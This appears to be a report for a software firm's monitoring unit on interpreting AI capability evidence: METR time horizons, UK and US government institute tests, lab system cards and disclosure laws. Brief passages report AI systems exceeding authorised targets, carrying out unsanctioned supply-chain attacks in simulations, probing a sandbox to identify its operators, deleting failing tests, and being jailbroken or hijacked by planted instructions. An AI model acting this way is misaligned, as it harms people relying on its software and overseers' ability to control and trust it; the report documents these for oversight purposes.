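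METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, expanded the task set from 170 to 228 and increased the number of tasks that take humans eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR also fixed or removed tasks with confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or easy ways to cheat. Only 5 of the 31 long tasks had measured human times, and the rest had estimated times.

The new tasks changed the results for old models. GPT-5's 50% horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, a gain of 55% for a model that had not changed at all, while the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. Because recent models moved up and old ones down, the trend became steeper:

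| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, version 1.1 | Growth in a year, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

The last column is calculated from the doubling time. A doubling time of 131 days gives about 2.8 doublings in 365 days, which multiplies the time horizon by about 6.9. The choice of starting year affects the doubling time more than the change of tasks does, so a slide that gives a doubling time without the starting year leaves out essential context. The figure since 2019 also mixes versions, because METR kept its old estimates for pre-2023 models instead of running them on the new tasks.

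METR changed its testing software in the same update. When it ran the original tasks on both versions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 122 minutes on the old software and 164 minutes on the new. That difference was within the margin of error, but GPT-4o and o3, two older OpenAI models, scored significantly better on the old software. METR also found a mistake in its curve-fitting and corrected the results on 3 March 2026. A horizon copied before that date may no longer match the one on METR's page.

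By spring the new tasks were also becoming too easy to measure the best models. On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Any estimate above 16 hours should go into the claim log as "more than 16 hours", without the specific figure.

METR released the latest version, TH2, on 20 November 2026 alongside *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), its report on how far public models could speed up AI research. TH2 added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the main results: recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

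That pace is roughly tenfold growth in a year. It isn't clearly an acceleration, since 3.6 months is about 110 days, which lies between the two recent doubling times from version 1.1. Astra's time horizon also fits the earlier trend. METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. Doubling every 3.6 months would raise that to about 46 hours after seven months, and Astra, which was on the market by September, is at roughly 40. The agreement is only rough because the two estimates come from different sets of tasks.

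News reports are a poor source for these numbers. Both Faisal and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) say that the original chart showed a doubling every four months. The March 2025 figure was seven months, and four months is close to the later trend for models since 2023. A reader who compared "four months" with "3.6 months" would conclude that the doubling time had barely changed since the first chart, although it had roughly halved. The unit should copy each horizon and its interval from METR's own page and record the version beside it.

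#### Results on judgment tasks

Most of METR's tasks have answers that a program can check. This favours current models, because developers can train them by trial and error on work that can be checked automatically, including much of coding and mathematics. For this reason, METR also reported in November on work that needs judgment.

In one task, models had to design a new AI evaluation. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful for their own work. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Still, Newsroom America reports that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Presumably a design can be competent without being one a busy researcher wants to use.

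These results can't support an estimate of doubling time, because there are few judgment tasks, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish. The tasks, such as grading philosophy, are also remote from Tarnbrook's business. Still, the results give the firm a reason to sort its maintenance jobs into two groups before applying a horizon to them. One group is repairs that existing automatic tests can check, which resemble the work METR measures. The other is judgment calls, such as whether to patch or replace a 20-year-old billing module. These don't resemble that work, so a rising horizon is weak evidence that a model can make them well.

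### How late the measurements come

METR keeps a dated log of the models it adds. The table compares some of its entries with the developers' release dates.

| Model | Release | Added to METR's page | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 19 November 2025 | 19 November 2025 | None |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 September 2025 | 1 day |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 19 November 2025 | 13 days |
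| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 20 February 2026 | 15 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 19 December 2025 | 25 days |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 4 February 2026 | 55 days |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 3 February 2026 | 77 days |

METR needs at least one to two weeks to complete the thousand or so runs, which in theory take about a day, because equipment breaks, tasks need fixing and people have to review suspected cheating. It published its result for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on the day of the model's release, so it must have started earlier. METR sometimes gets early access, including for its assessments inside companies, but it publishes a horizon only once the model is public. Results for open-weight models are also delayed because METR must find a hosting company that runs the model correctly and stores none of METR's private tasks.

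METR does not measure every model. After the May update, it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a horizon. It has limited staff, prioritizes tests relevant to the risks of autonomous AI, and warns readers not to treat the page as a complete record of the most capable models. The unit should record missing models as "not measured".

The longest delay affected the whole chart. METR added Mythos Preview on 8 May, and Nguyen and Fithian still described it as the chart's final point in October. The next version of the chart appeared on 20 November, more than six months after the May update. In between, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. A monitoring unit that watched only this chart would have seen no new results during one of the busiest periods so far. The unit also needs the software version of the ECI to cover such gaps.

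### How far to trust the hours

METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 shows how uncertain a single time horizon can be. Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the central estimate was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally. The top of the interval is more than 12 times the bottom, or about 3.6 doublings, which is about 13 months of progress even at the fast pace of one doubling every 3.6 months. The measurement couldn't distinguish a model four months behind the central estimate from one more than eight months ahead of it.

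The interval is so wide because few tasks in the test were too hard for the model. METR calculates the interval by drawing a random sample of its groups of related tasks, then of the tasks in each group, then of the attempts at each task, and refitting the curve. It repeats this many times to see how much the horizon varies. Cotra counts 19 software tasks of more than eight hours, of which Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and never solved the other five. The estimated horizon becomes much longer if a random sample happens to leave out two or three of those five, and much shorter if it includes them twice.

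One model may still be better than another when their intervals overlap. The intervals show how much a horizon might change with an entirely new set of tasks, but METR gives different models largely the same tasks, so an unusually easy set would raise both horizons. METR publishes its raw data, so for a close comparison, an analyst at Tarnbrook can check how often each model solved the same long tasks.

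#### Is a doubling always the same size?

To fit its curve, METR assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated each task's difficulty from the models' results, then fitted a flexible curve of difficulty against human time. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 25-minute task was hardly more difficult for the models than a 3-minute one. Elsewhere it rose in a nearly straight line. A model therefore needed much less improvement to extend its time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

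To test their method, they fitted it to four fifths of the task groups, predicted the results on the remaining fifth, and repeated this until they had predicted every group. Their method did better than a version of METR's curve on all 12 measures of accuracy they used. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the GPT-4 generation. The two methods gave nearly the same results for the strongest models. The correction therefore matters for explaining the growth of 2023 and 2024, but makes little difference to Tarnbrook's current figures.

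Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend. As with the ECI, the fit doesn't use release dates. Nguyen and Fithian also calculated an ability score for each model without converting difficulty into hours. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, so METR's chart seems to be a good record of ability on these tasks even where its hours are doubtful.

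Their warning about longer tasks matters more for the November figures. Difficulty may not keep rising in a straight line beyond a day of human work. If it hardly rises between one day and one week, a small improvement could move a model from an eight-hour horizon to a forty-hour one. If it rises steeply there, real progress could barely change the horizon. TH2 covers this range, and most of its human times are estimates.

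#### Errors in the human times

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong on 29 November, examined a different weakness. METR treats the time a human needs for each task as exactly known, although the figure may come from two or three people or from an expert's guess. Carrying that uncertainty through to the final results made the intervals around the horizons 14% wider. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

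The trend in time horizons can be right even when the levels are wrong. If METR's experts all take twice as long as the people you have in mind, every task length and every horizon should be halved. Horizons of 2, 4 and 8 hours become 1, 2 and 4, but there are still two doublings between the first model and the last.

Leaving out failed human attempts probably makes METR's time horizons too low. METR averages only the successful attempts, and people who gave up would probably have needed longer than those who finished. Accounting for the failures raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. METR also cautions that its experts probably take longer than people who know the project, which would make the horizons too high, and the two errors may not cancel out.

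An error that grows with task length would be worse, because it would change the trend too. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, those tasks would look shorter than they are for an ordinary expert. Recent models' horizons, which depend on the long tasks, would then be too low, and the true doubling time would be shorter than the published one. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this and asked METR for the data. Estimated times could bias the trend in the opposite direction if experts tend to overestimate week-long work. The stable doubling time is therefore reassuring about random errors and errors that affect all tasks alike, but not about errors that grow with task length.

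#### Applying the figures to the staffing plan

Astra's 50% horizon is about 40 hours. If its curve has the same slope as GPT-5's, its 80% horizon is 40 divided by 5.5, or about 7 hours. An error of a factor of 2.3 in either direction gives a range of 3 to 17 hours. This guess will do for a first look, but the unit should replace it with METR's published 80% figure.

If Tarnbrook's trial with new hires gives a ratio of four, the plan's one-hour limit corresponds to 4 hours on METR's scale, which is below the central estimate and slightly above the bottom of the range. For self-contained repairs with good automatic tests, the plan's assumption that AI can do the one-hour jobs is therefore reasonable at 80% reliability, though not certain. The assumption that people must do all longer repairs of this kind already looks doubtful, since 7 hours on METR's scale would be nearly two hours for an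 experienced engineer. METR's figures support neither assumption for work that no test can check. For that work, the firm would need evidence from its own trials or from studies of real work, such as METR's separate research on productivity.

This measure is less useful for the other two decisions. METR's tasks include cyber security, but a single horizon for all fields doesn't show what an attack costs or which systems it would work on. For the supplier contract, the gaps in coverage and the wide intervals make the horizon a poor way to rank close competitors. Tarnbrook can log the horizon once per major release, with both success rates, the interval, the version and the two dates, and rank suppliers using the Coding Agent Index and its own tests.

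## Following the government testing institutes in the UK and the US

METR's time horizons don't show which attacks a model can carry out or what they cost, and Tarnbrook's security team needs to know both. Governments want the same information. Britain and the United States each have an institute that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, often with access that no customer gets, and publishes some of its results for free.

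### The British institute's access to models

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body set up in 2023. By February 2024 it was testing models before their release. Developers give it access voluntarily. According to its blog, AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, and AISI tested a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 a year later. AISI signed a new research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and began working with Microsoft in May 2026.

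A government institute can also test models with their safeguards off. A customer who asks a public model to break into a network may get a refusal and not learn whether the model could have done it.

AISI withholds the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse, and it works with developers to fix the weaknesses it finds in their safeguards. It publishes results for named models in blog posts, and chooses which models to cover and when. Its post on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview came out in April 2026, the same month Anthropic announced the model.

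### The Trends Report and how fast it dated

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) was the institute's first public summary of two years of testing. It covers more than 30 models and shows the best result so far on each test, but does not compare named models or developers.

| Field | Measure | Earlier result | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Success on apprentice-level tasks | Under 9% (late 2023) | 50% |
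| Cyber | Length of task completed half the time | Under 10 minutes (early 2023) | Over an hour |
| Biology | Score on open-ended questions (experts: 38%) | About 23% (2022) | About 61% |
| Autonomy | Success on software tasks that take a person an hour or more | Under 5% (late 2023) | Over 40% |
| Autonomy | Success on 11 tests of skills a model would need to copy itself | Under 5% (early 2023) | Over 60% |

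The biology scores are calculated from AISI's statement that models went from 40% below the expert score to 60% above it. These percentages are relative to the expert score. The experts, who held PhDs or had similar experience, scored 38%, so 60% above that is 61%, not 98%. AISI also found that non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9) of writing a workable laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with non-experts who had only the internet.

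These figures probably understate what the models could do. When AISI spent two weeks improving the scaffold for one leading model, the model's success rate on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The model also reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the text budget it needed with the old scaffold.

The Trends Report estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete doubled about every eight months. By February 2026 AISI's estimate was 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Task length would grow 2.8 times in a year at the older rate and 5.9 times at the newer one. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend. AISI didn't know whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a new trend, and its cyber evaluations can reveal little about which it was because the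 two models were scoring near 100% on them.

The February estimate assumes that a model succeeds 80% of the time and may process at most 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). AISI later found that raising this limit changes both the measured ability and how fast frontier capability appears to improve, so the claim log should give the limit beside any doubling time.

AISI had not listed a second edition of the Trends Report by late October 2026. The first edition is still a good baseline for the years up to 2025, but a slide that uses it to describe today's models is badly out of date.

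### The Zero Energy result

A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which a model has to carry out a long attack by itself. The Trends Report gave results for the first three of nine stages in one range. Models were getting better at the easiest of the three but rarely completed the other two. Four months later, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network.

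On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results from its hardest range so far. Zero Energy has stronger security controls, and its designers planted no way in, so a model has to find its own. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped its twelfth, according to EconoTimes's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

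GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). A typical run took longer and probably cost more.

The test conditions favoured the attacker. The models' cyber safeguards were off, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The result doesn't show that someone with the public version could break into Tarnbrook. Twelve successes in 12 runs also don't prove that the attack always works, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would have a 5% chance of succeeding in all 12.

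A change from "never" to "always" also exaggerates the improvement. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private testing company Irregular, compares Sol and GPT-6 Astra on FrontierCyber, a set of challenges on real software and hardware. From Sol to Astra, success rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any "elite" challenges. This is a big gain for one generation, but Astra still failed most of the medium and hard challenges. Sol did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones, so either the difficulty labels are rough or there were few challenges at each level.

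Criminals would find these abilities most useful in a model they can download. In July 2026, AISI published its first estimate of how far such models trail the best closed ones on cyber tasks. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The new range includes Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven months.

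GPT-6 Astra was on sale by September 2026. If the lag stays at four to seven months, a downloadable model of similar ability would appear between January and April 2027. This is a rough guess, because AISI measured the lag on earlier tests, but it gives the security team a date to work to, and reviewing the 30-day patching rule before January would take little effort. Another reason not to wait is that the National Cyber Security Centre, the government agency that advised AISI on its harder ranges, responded to the Zero Energy result by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*).

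### Following the blog and using the tools

AISI published about 40 blog posts between February and late October 2026, roughly one a week, but only two between 23 July and 28 September. Perhaps a dozen of the 40 reported measurements of what models can do, and most of the others covered methods, tools and partnerships. The blog has no visible newsletter or feed, so the easiest way to follow it is to set up a page-change alert and check by hand after every big model release.

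Posts about behaviour also belong in the log. On 28 September AISI reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks tamper with software that other people rely on. Tarnbrook delivers software to hospitals, so the maintenance group should see this finding beside Astra's coding scores.

A company can also use AISI's open-source software. Inspect is a framework for testing language models, including agents that use tools, and Inspect Evals adds dozens of ready-made tests. Tarnbrook would probably learn more by using Inspect to test models on 50 repairs that its own engineers completed last year, with the solutions removed. Each shortlisted model would get the same scaffold and budget, and the projects' automatic tests would score its repairs.

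Other tools help with parts of this trial. The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit keeps the agent in an isolated environment. Inspect Scout and Transect help people examine the transcripts, where they could notice that a model had deleted a failing test. To save money, optstop ends runs once the estimate is precise enough.

Isolating an AI agent is harder than it sounds. In April AISI put an open-source agent inside a sandbox on its own research platform. Despite the initial countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of the human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research. Tarnbrook should keep client data off any machine it uses for a similar trial.

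### Three names for the American centre

The American institute belongs to NIST, the US standards agency, and began as the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI). In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence", or SI, is President Trump's preferred term for AI, so an "SI evaluation" may test ordinary models. The unit should set search alerts for all three names, because older documents keep the name the institute had when they were published.

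NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* says its job is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests of abilities that could threaten national security, chiefly in cyber security, biology and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models. OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with the centre since the Biden administration. Google, Microsoft and xAI also made testing agreements, but in May 2026 the Commerce Department removed the details from its website without explanation, as Transformer reported in *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The removal doesn't show that the agreements have ended.

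#### Assessments of Chinese models

The centre's most useful public work is on Chinese models. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. In software engineering and cyber security, the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. When testers used a common trick to get around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as agents built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted to hijack them.

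The announcement quoted Lutnick saying that "American AI dominates", and the centre's mandate includes promoting American standards abroad. Its later assessments include findings less flattering to American models than a reader might reasonably expect from this. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the Chinese model matched GPT-5.2, which was six months older, in overall ability and Claude Opus 4.6, which was only four months older, in cyber ability. It also found GLM-5.2 potentially harder to hijack than other Chinese open-weight models.

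AISI also found GLM-5.2 comparable to Opus 4.6 on its narrow cyber tasks. This agreement makes the result more credible, but the two institutes share research and model testing, so their findings aren't fully independent.

The centre's chart uses the same kind of scale as LMArena, so a 100-point gain would raise a model's chance of solving a task from 50% to 64%.

### Which American reports have stopped

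On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. Under the order, developers can voluntarily give the government access to a frontier model up to 30 days before wider release. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cyber defence agency must build a classified process for testing models' cyber abilities. The director of the NSA decides when to share the results with developers and researchers.

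A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on model reviews while the order took effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story and adds that CAISI would probably keep testing models internally. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the Office of Senator Ted Budd, contains a 30 June letter in which the Republican senator asked the administration to let the centre publish again.

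ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from 8 November, went further and reported that the centre "has stopped publishing its research". It also cited two anonymous former officials who said the White House had recently asked the centre's leaders to report informally to one of its offices. The centre had lost one director within days in April and another in July, so the head of NIST was also its acting director. Its $10 million budget was about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

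The list of the centre's output kept by NIST shows that the statement about publishing was too broad. Several documents came out after the June instruction:

| Date in 2026 | Publication |
|---|---|
| 17 July | Assessment of GLM-5.2 |
| July | Joint assessment with AISI of the Chinese model Kimi K3's cyber abilities |
| 17 September | Assessment of GLM-5.3's cyber abilities |
| Autumn | Guidance on preparing for incidents while training and testing models |
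| 24 November | Draft guidance on measuring uplift |

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) noted in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the centre had assessed GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model. In their own tests at Anthropic, simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The centre's assessment is especially useful because Anthropic competes with GLM's developer.

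The centre has stopped publishing only its reviews of American frontier models, a smaller change than the headlines suggest. These reviews were rare even before June. The last one on NIST's list is the o1 test of December 2024, so outsiders had gone 18 months without a new one when the White House stepped in. Since then, American models have appeared in public assessments mainly for comparison with Chinese ones.

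The centre has also reportedly dropped findings on censorship and propaganda from its assessments of Chinese models. The 2025 DeepSeek evaluation included them, reporting that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as American models did. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked in an August letter to Lutnick why the centre no longer published such findings. The key findings on GLM-5.2 don't mention censorship or propaganda. This affects Tarnbrook only if it uses a Chinese model to answer questions from the public.

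The assessments of Chinese models' abilities and the guidance on methods have continued. In November, NIST asked for comments by 22 February 2027 on a draft of *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is the improvement in what people can do with AI compared with what they can do without it. The draft should help Tarnbrook if it ever runs a controlled trial with its own engineers, but it explains how to measure uplift and can't replace actual measurements.

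### The international network and other governments

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings the government institutes together. It first met in San Francisco in November 2024 and met in Seoul in July 2026. The network publishes agreed practices and open questions, and occasionally runs joint testing exercises, including one on agents in 2025. It doesn't publish model scores regularly, so checking its publications two or three times a year is enough.

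Japan's AI Safety Institute is a better source of results. On 30 October 2026 it published a note and a detailed report on GLM-5.3's ability to write attack code. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that the model's ability was more than double its predecessor's. The institute published about six weeks after the American centre assessed the same model, so it is more useful for checking a finding than for early warning. A unit without a Japanese speaker can use machine translation to decide whether a report is worth reading closely, and should have a person check any figure before it goes into the log.

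NIST's own testing programme with secret datasets could become a second American source if it expands from image analysis to software or cyber security.

### How much weight to give each institute

AISI should be the security team's main government source. It publishes often, usually explains its test conditions, and can test versions of models that almost nobody else can. But the unit can't plan around AISI's publications, because AISI keeps no fixed schedule and depends on developers' cooperation. The Zero Energy post covered models from one company and came at least two months after GPT-6 Astra went on sale. AISI expects to test other labs' models, but until then the result can't show whether OpenAI's models are more dangerous than Anthropic's or Google's. For the staffing plan and the supplier contract, AISI's blog is mostly background reading.

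CAISSI is worth following only for its assessments of Chinese open-weight models and its guidance on methods. The unit should use NIST's full list of news, because the centre's own front page can still show the July assessment of GLM-5.2 as its latest. The assessments of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 came out 31 and 34 days after the models' release. If the next leading Chinese model has no assessment 60 days after its release, Tarnbrook should record that this output has stopped as well. By early December, eleven weeks had passed since the GLM-5.3 assessment, but the two assessments before it were also two months apart, so the gap alone is weak evidence that the assessments have stopped.

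No public source fully replaces what the centre learns from testing American models before release, and the classified results may never be published. But public sources are reasonable substitutes when assessing the effects on Tarnbrook. AISI's evaluations and Irregular's reports cover the leading American models' cyber abilities. Epoch AI's Cyber ECI tracks the gap between open and closed models, and AISI and the Japanese institute study particular open models more closely. Irregular is a private company, so before relying on one of its reports the unit should find out who paid for the test and whether the developer could veto publication.

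## Reading what the labs publish

On the day a lab releases a model, almost all the detailed evidence about it comes from the lab itself. Nobody knows the model better, and nobody has more reason to flatter it. The unit will mostly meet six kinds of document:

| Document | When it appears | What the unit can take from it |
|---|---|---|
| Launch post | Release day | What is on sale, and the lab's favourite scores |
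| System card | Release day, with later amendments | Test results, risk ratings, names of outside testers |
| Periodic risk report | Every few months (Anthropic: February and August 2026) | Evidence about models that aren't on sale |
| Safety framework | Whenever the lab revises it | What the risk ratings mean |
| Research paper | No schedule | Results in enough detail to check |
| Incident report | No schedule | Things a model did that nobody had tested for |

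Launch posts need the most suspicion. OpenAI reported in its launch post for GPT-6 Astra that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, 99.9% on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench, a security test. OpenAI says Astra saturates all three, so the unit can stop charting them.

The same post compares how often two models went beyond their authorised target when a task was hard or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time "without production safeguards", and Astra never did. The sentence reporting these results leaves unclear whether Astra's safeguards were on. If they were, part of the improvement may come from the safeguards rather than the model, so the unit should find out the test conditions before it logs the comparison.

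Anthropic's 9 November launch post, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), says the models helped the company's engineers finish "otherwise-infeasible software migrations". This is the claim in the post's introduction closest to Tarnbrook's business, but it comes with no count of migrations, attempts or failures, so it belongs in the log as an anecdote.

Labs occasionally publish a warning before they launch a model. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, which was then unreleased. The system card followed on 3 September. Tarnbrook's security team would have had 27 days' notice, slightly less than its 30-day patching window.

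System cards also change after publication. OpenAI (2026) keeps a change log for the Astra card. On 22 September OpenAI logged that it had updated some of the alignment tests and put Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix. A week later it added another appendix, on always-on agents powered by Astra. It then covered related models in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) on 7 October and in *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 26 October. The unit should save a dated copy of each card on release day and another a month later.

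Safety frameworks explain the ratings. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Astra was the company's first model to reach "Critical" for cyber security, the highest level. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that both GPT-6.2 models, released in November, have the same cyber rating. Ratings saturate as benchmarks do, and this one can no longer show whether a new OpenAI model is better at attacking networks than the last, so the security team has to go back to the test results to find out.

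### Half an hour with a system card

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, is more than 200 pages long. Half an hour is enough if the reader spends ten minutes on the summary and introduction, fifteen on the two or three tests closest to the company's decisions, and five on the contents list.

| What to extract | Where to look | Entry for this card |
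|---|---|---|
| Model version | Introduction | One set of weights. Fable is on general sale, Mythos is for vetted users. Final snapshots unless marked otherwise |
| Effort setting, scaffold, token budget, attempts | The subsection on each test | One line per test, or "not stated" |
| Comparison models | Introduction, notes to charts | Rivals' scores mostly from the rivals or public leaderboards |
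| Threshold judgments | Executive summary | Weapons: CB-1 reached, CB-2 not. Automated AI research: low risk. Misalignment: low, previously very low |
| Outside testers | Introduction, then each section | Most tests in-house. METR on automated research |
| Tests dropped or added | Contents list, beside the previous card's | Names of the tests that differ |

The first row matters because Fable has extra safeguards that block some work in biology and cyber security, and Anthropic tests whichever version suits the purpose. The security team wants the Mythos scores because they show the underlying ability. But Tarnbrook's engineers would be using Fable, and Anthropic acknowledges that Fable's filters still block some harmless security work. Fable may do worse than a Mythos score suggests on a repair that involves a security hole.

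The summary gives no effort setting, scaffold, token budget or number of attempts, so a score copied from it can't go into the log on its own. Even the benchmark's name may not identify the test, because the contents list has ProgramBench twice, once under long context and once with several agents working together. Someone comparing suppliers has to know which of the two a rival ran.

Rivals' scores are the least reliable part of any card. Anthropic generally takes them from the other developers' publications or public leaderboards and runs only some itself, so two neighbouring bars on a chart can come from different scaffolds and budgets. Anthropic's comparisons between its own models are more reliable. For example, it reports that the new model matches or beats Fable 5 on agentic coding benchmarks at roughly half the cost per task.

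A score alone doesn't determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. A variant of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards was tested on running influence campaigns and scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its "Tier 2" threshold for harmful manipulation, but Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test seemed saturated and its targets were simulated people. Both are fair reasons, but they show that the company decides after seeing the score. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the November card, makes the same complaint about the biology tests and asks what higher score would have crossed the threshold. The log should record the score, the threshold, the decision and the stated reason.

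Outside testers may have seen a different model from the one on sale. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives a typical timetable. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, got access on 26 October and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release. Its public summary came out on 2 December, 15 days after the release. In a test about evading screening, an early variant with OpenAI's separate biological filters off rarely refused requests. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new variant that refused every one. This is good evidence that outside testing can change a product, but it also means that an outside result needs the date and variant beside it.

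#### Comparing the contents lists

Comparing names is a more reliable way to find dropped tests than comparing section numbers, because the same number can cover different subjects in different cards. Section 6.4.9 of the September card covers what happens when the system falls back to another behaviour. In the November card, according to Mowshowitz's walk-through, Section 6.4.9 covers whether the model will publish harmful content to public package registries, where programmers download shared code. A firm that builds hospital software from such packages has reason to read that section.

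Dropped tests are easier to miss. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate headings for static and multi-turn jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards, in one message or several). OpenAI's update on GPT-6 Sol and Luna a month later has a heading only for multi-turn jailbreaks. The company may have retired the static test, moved it under a broader heading or left it out of a shorter document. When a heading is missing, analysts should search the text before recording the test as "not reported" in the log.

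The contents list also helps to check how independent an outside index is of a lab's own results. Anthropic's September card has headings for some version of eight of the nine tests in Artificial Analysis's current Intelligence Index. The index is still a useful check on Anthropic's figures, but if the lab has concentrated on those eight tests, its scores will look good in both places for the same reason.

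### What the law makes labs publish

Three sets of rules now lie behind these documents. They apply to the largest developers, which the laws identify partly by training compute.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What anyone can read | What only officials receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | The developer's safety framework, and a report with each new model that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators | Reports of critical safety incidents, and regular summaries of risks from internal use |
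| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Much the same as in California | Incident reports, due within 72 hours |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose AI | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026. Signing the code is voluntary | A summary of the training data, and in some cases shortened safety documents | Full safety reports on each model, and reports of serious incidents |

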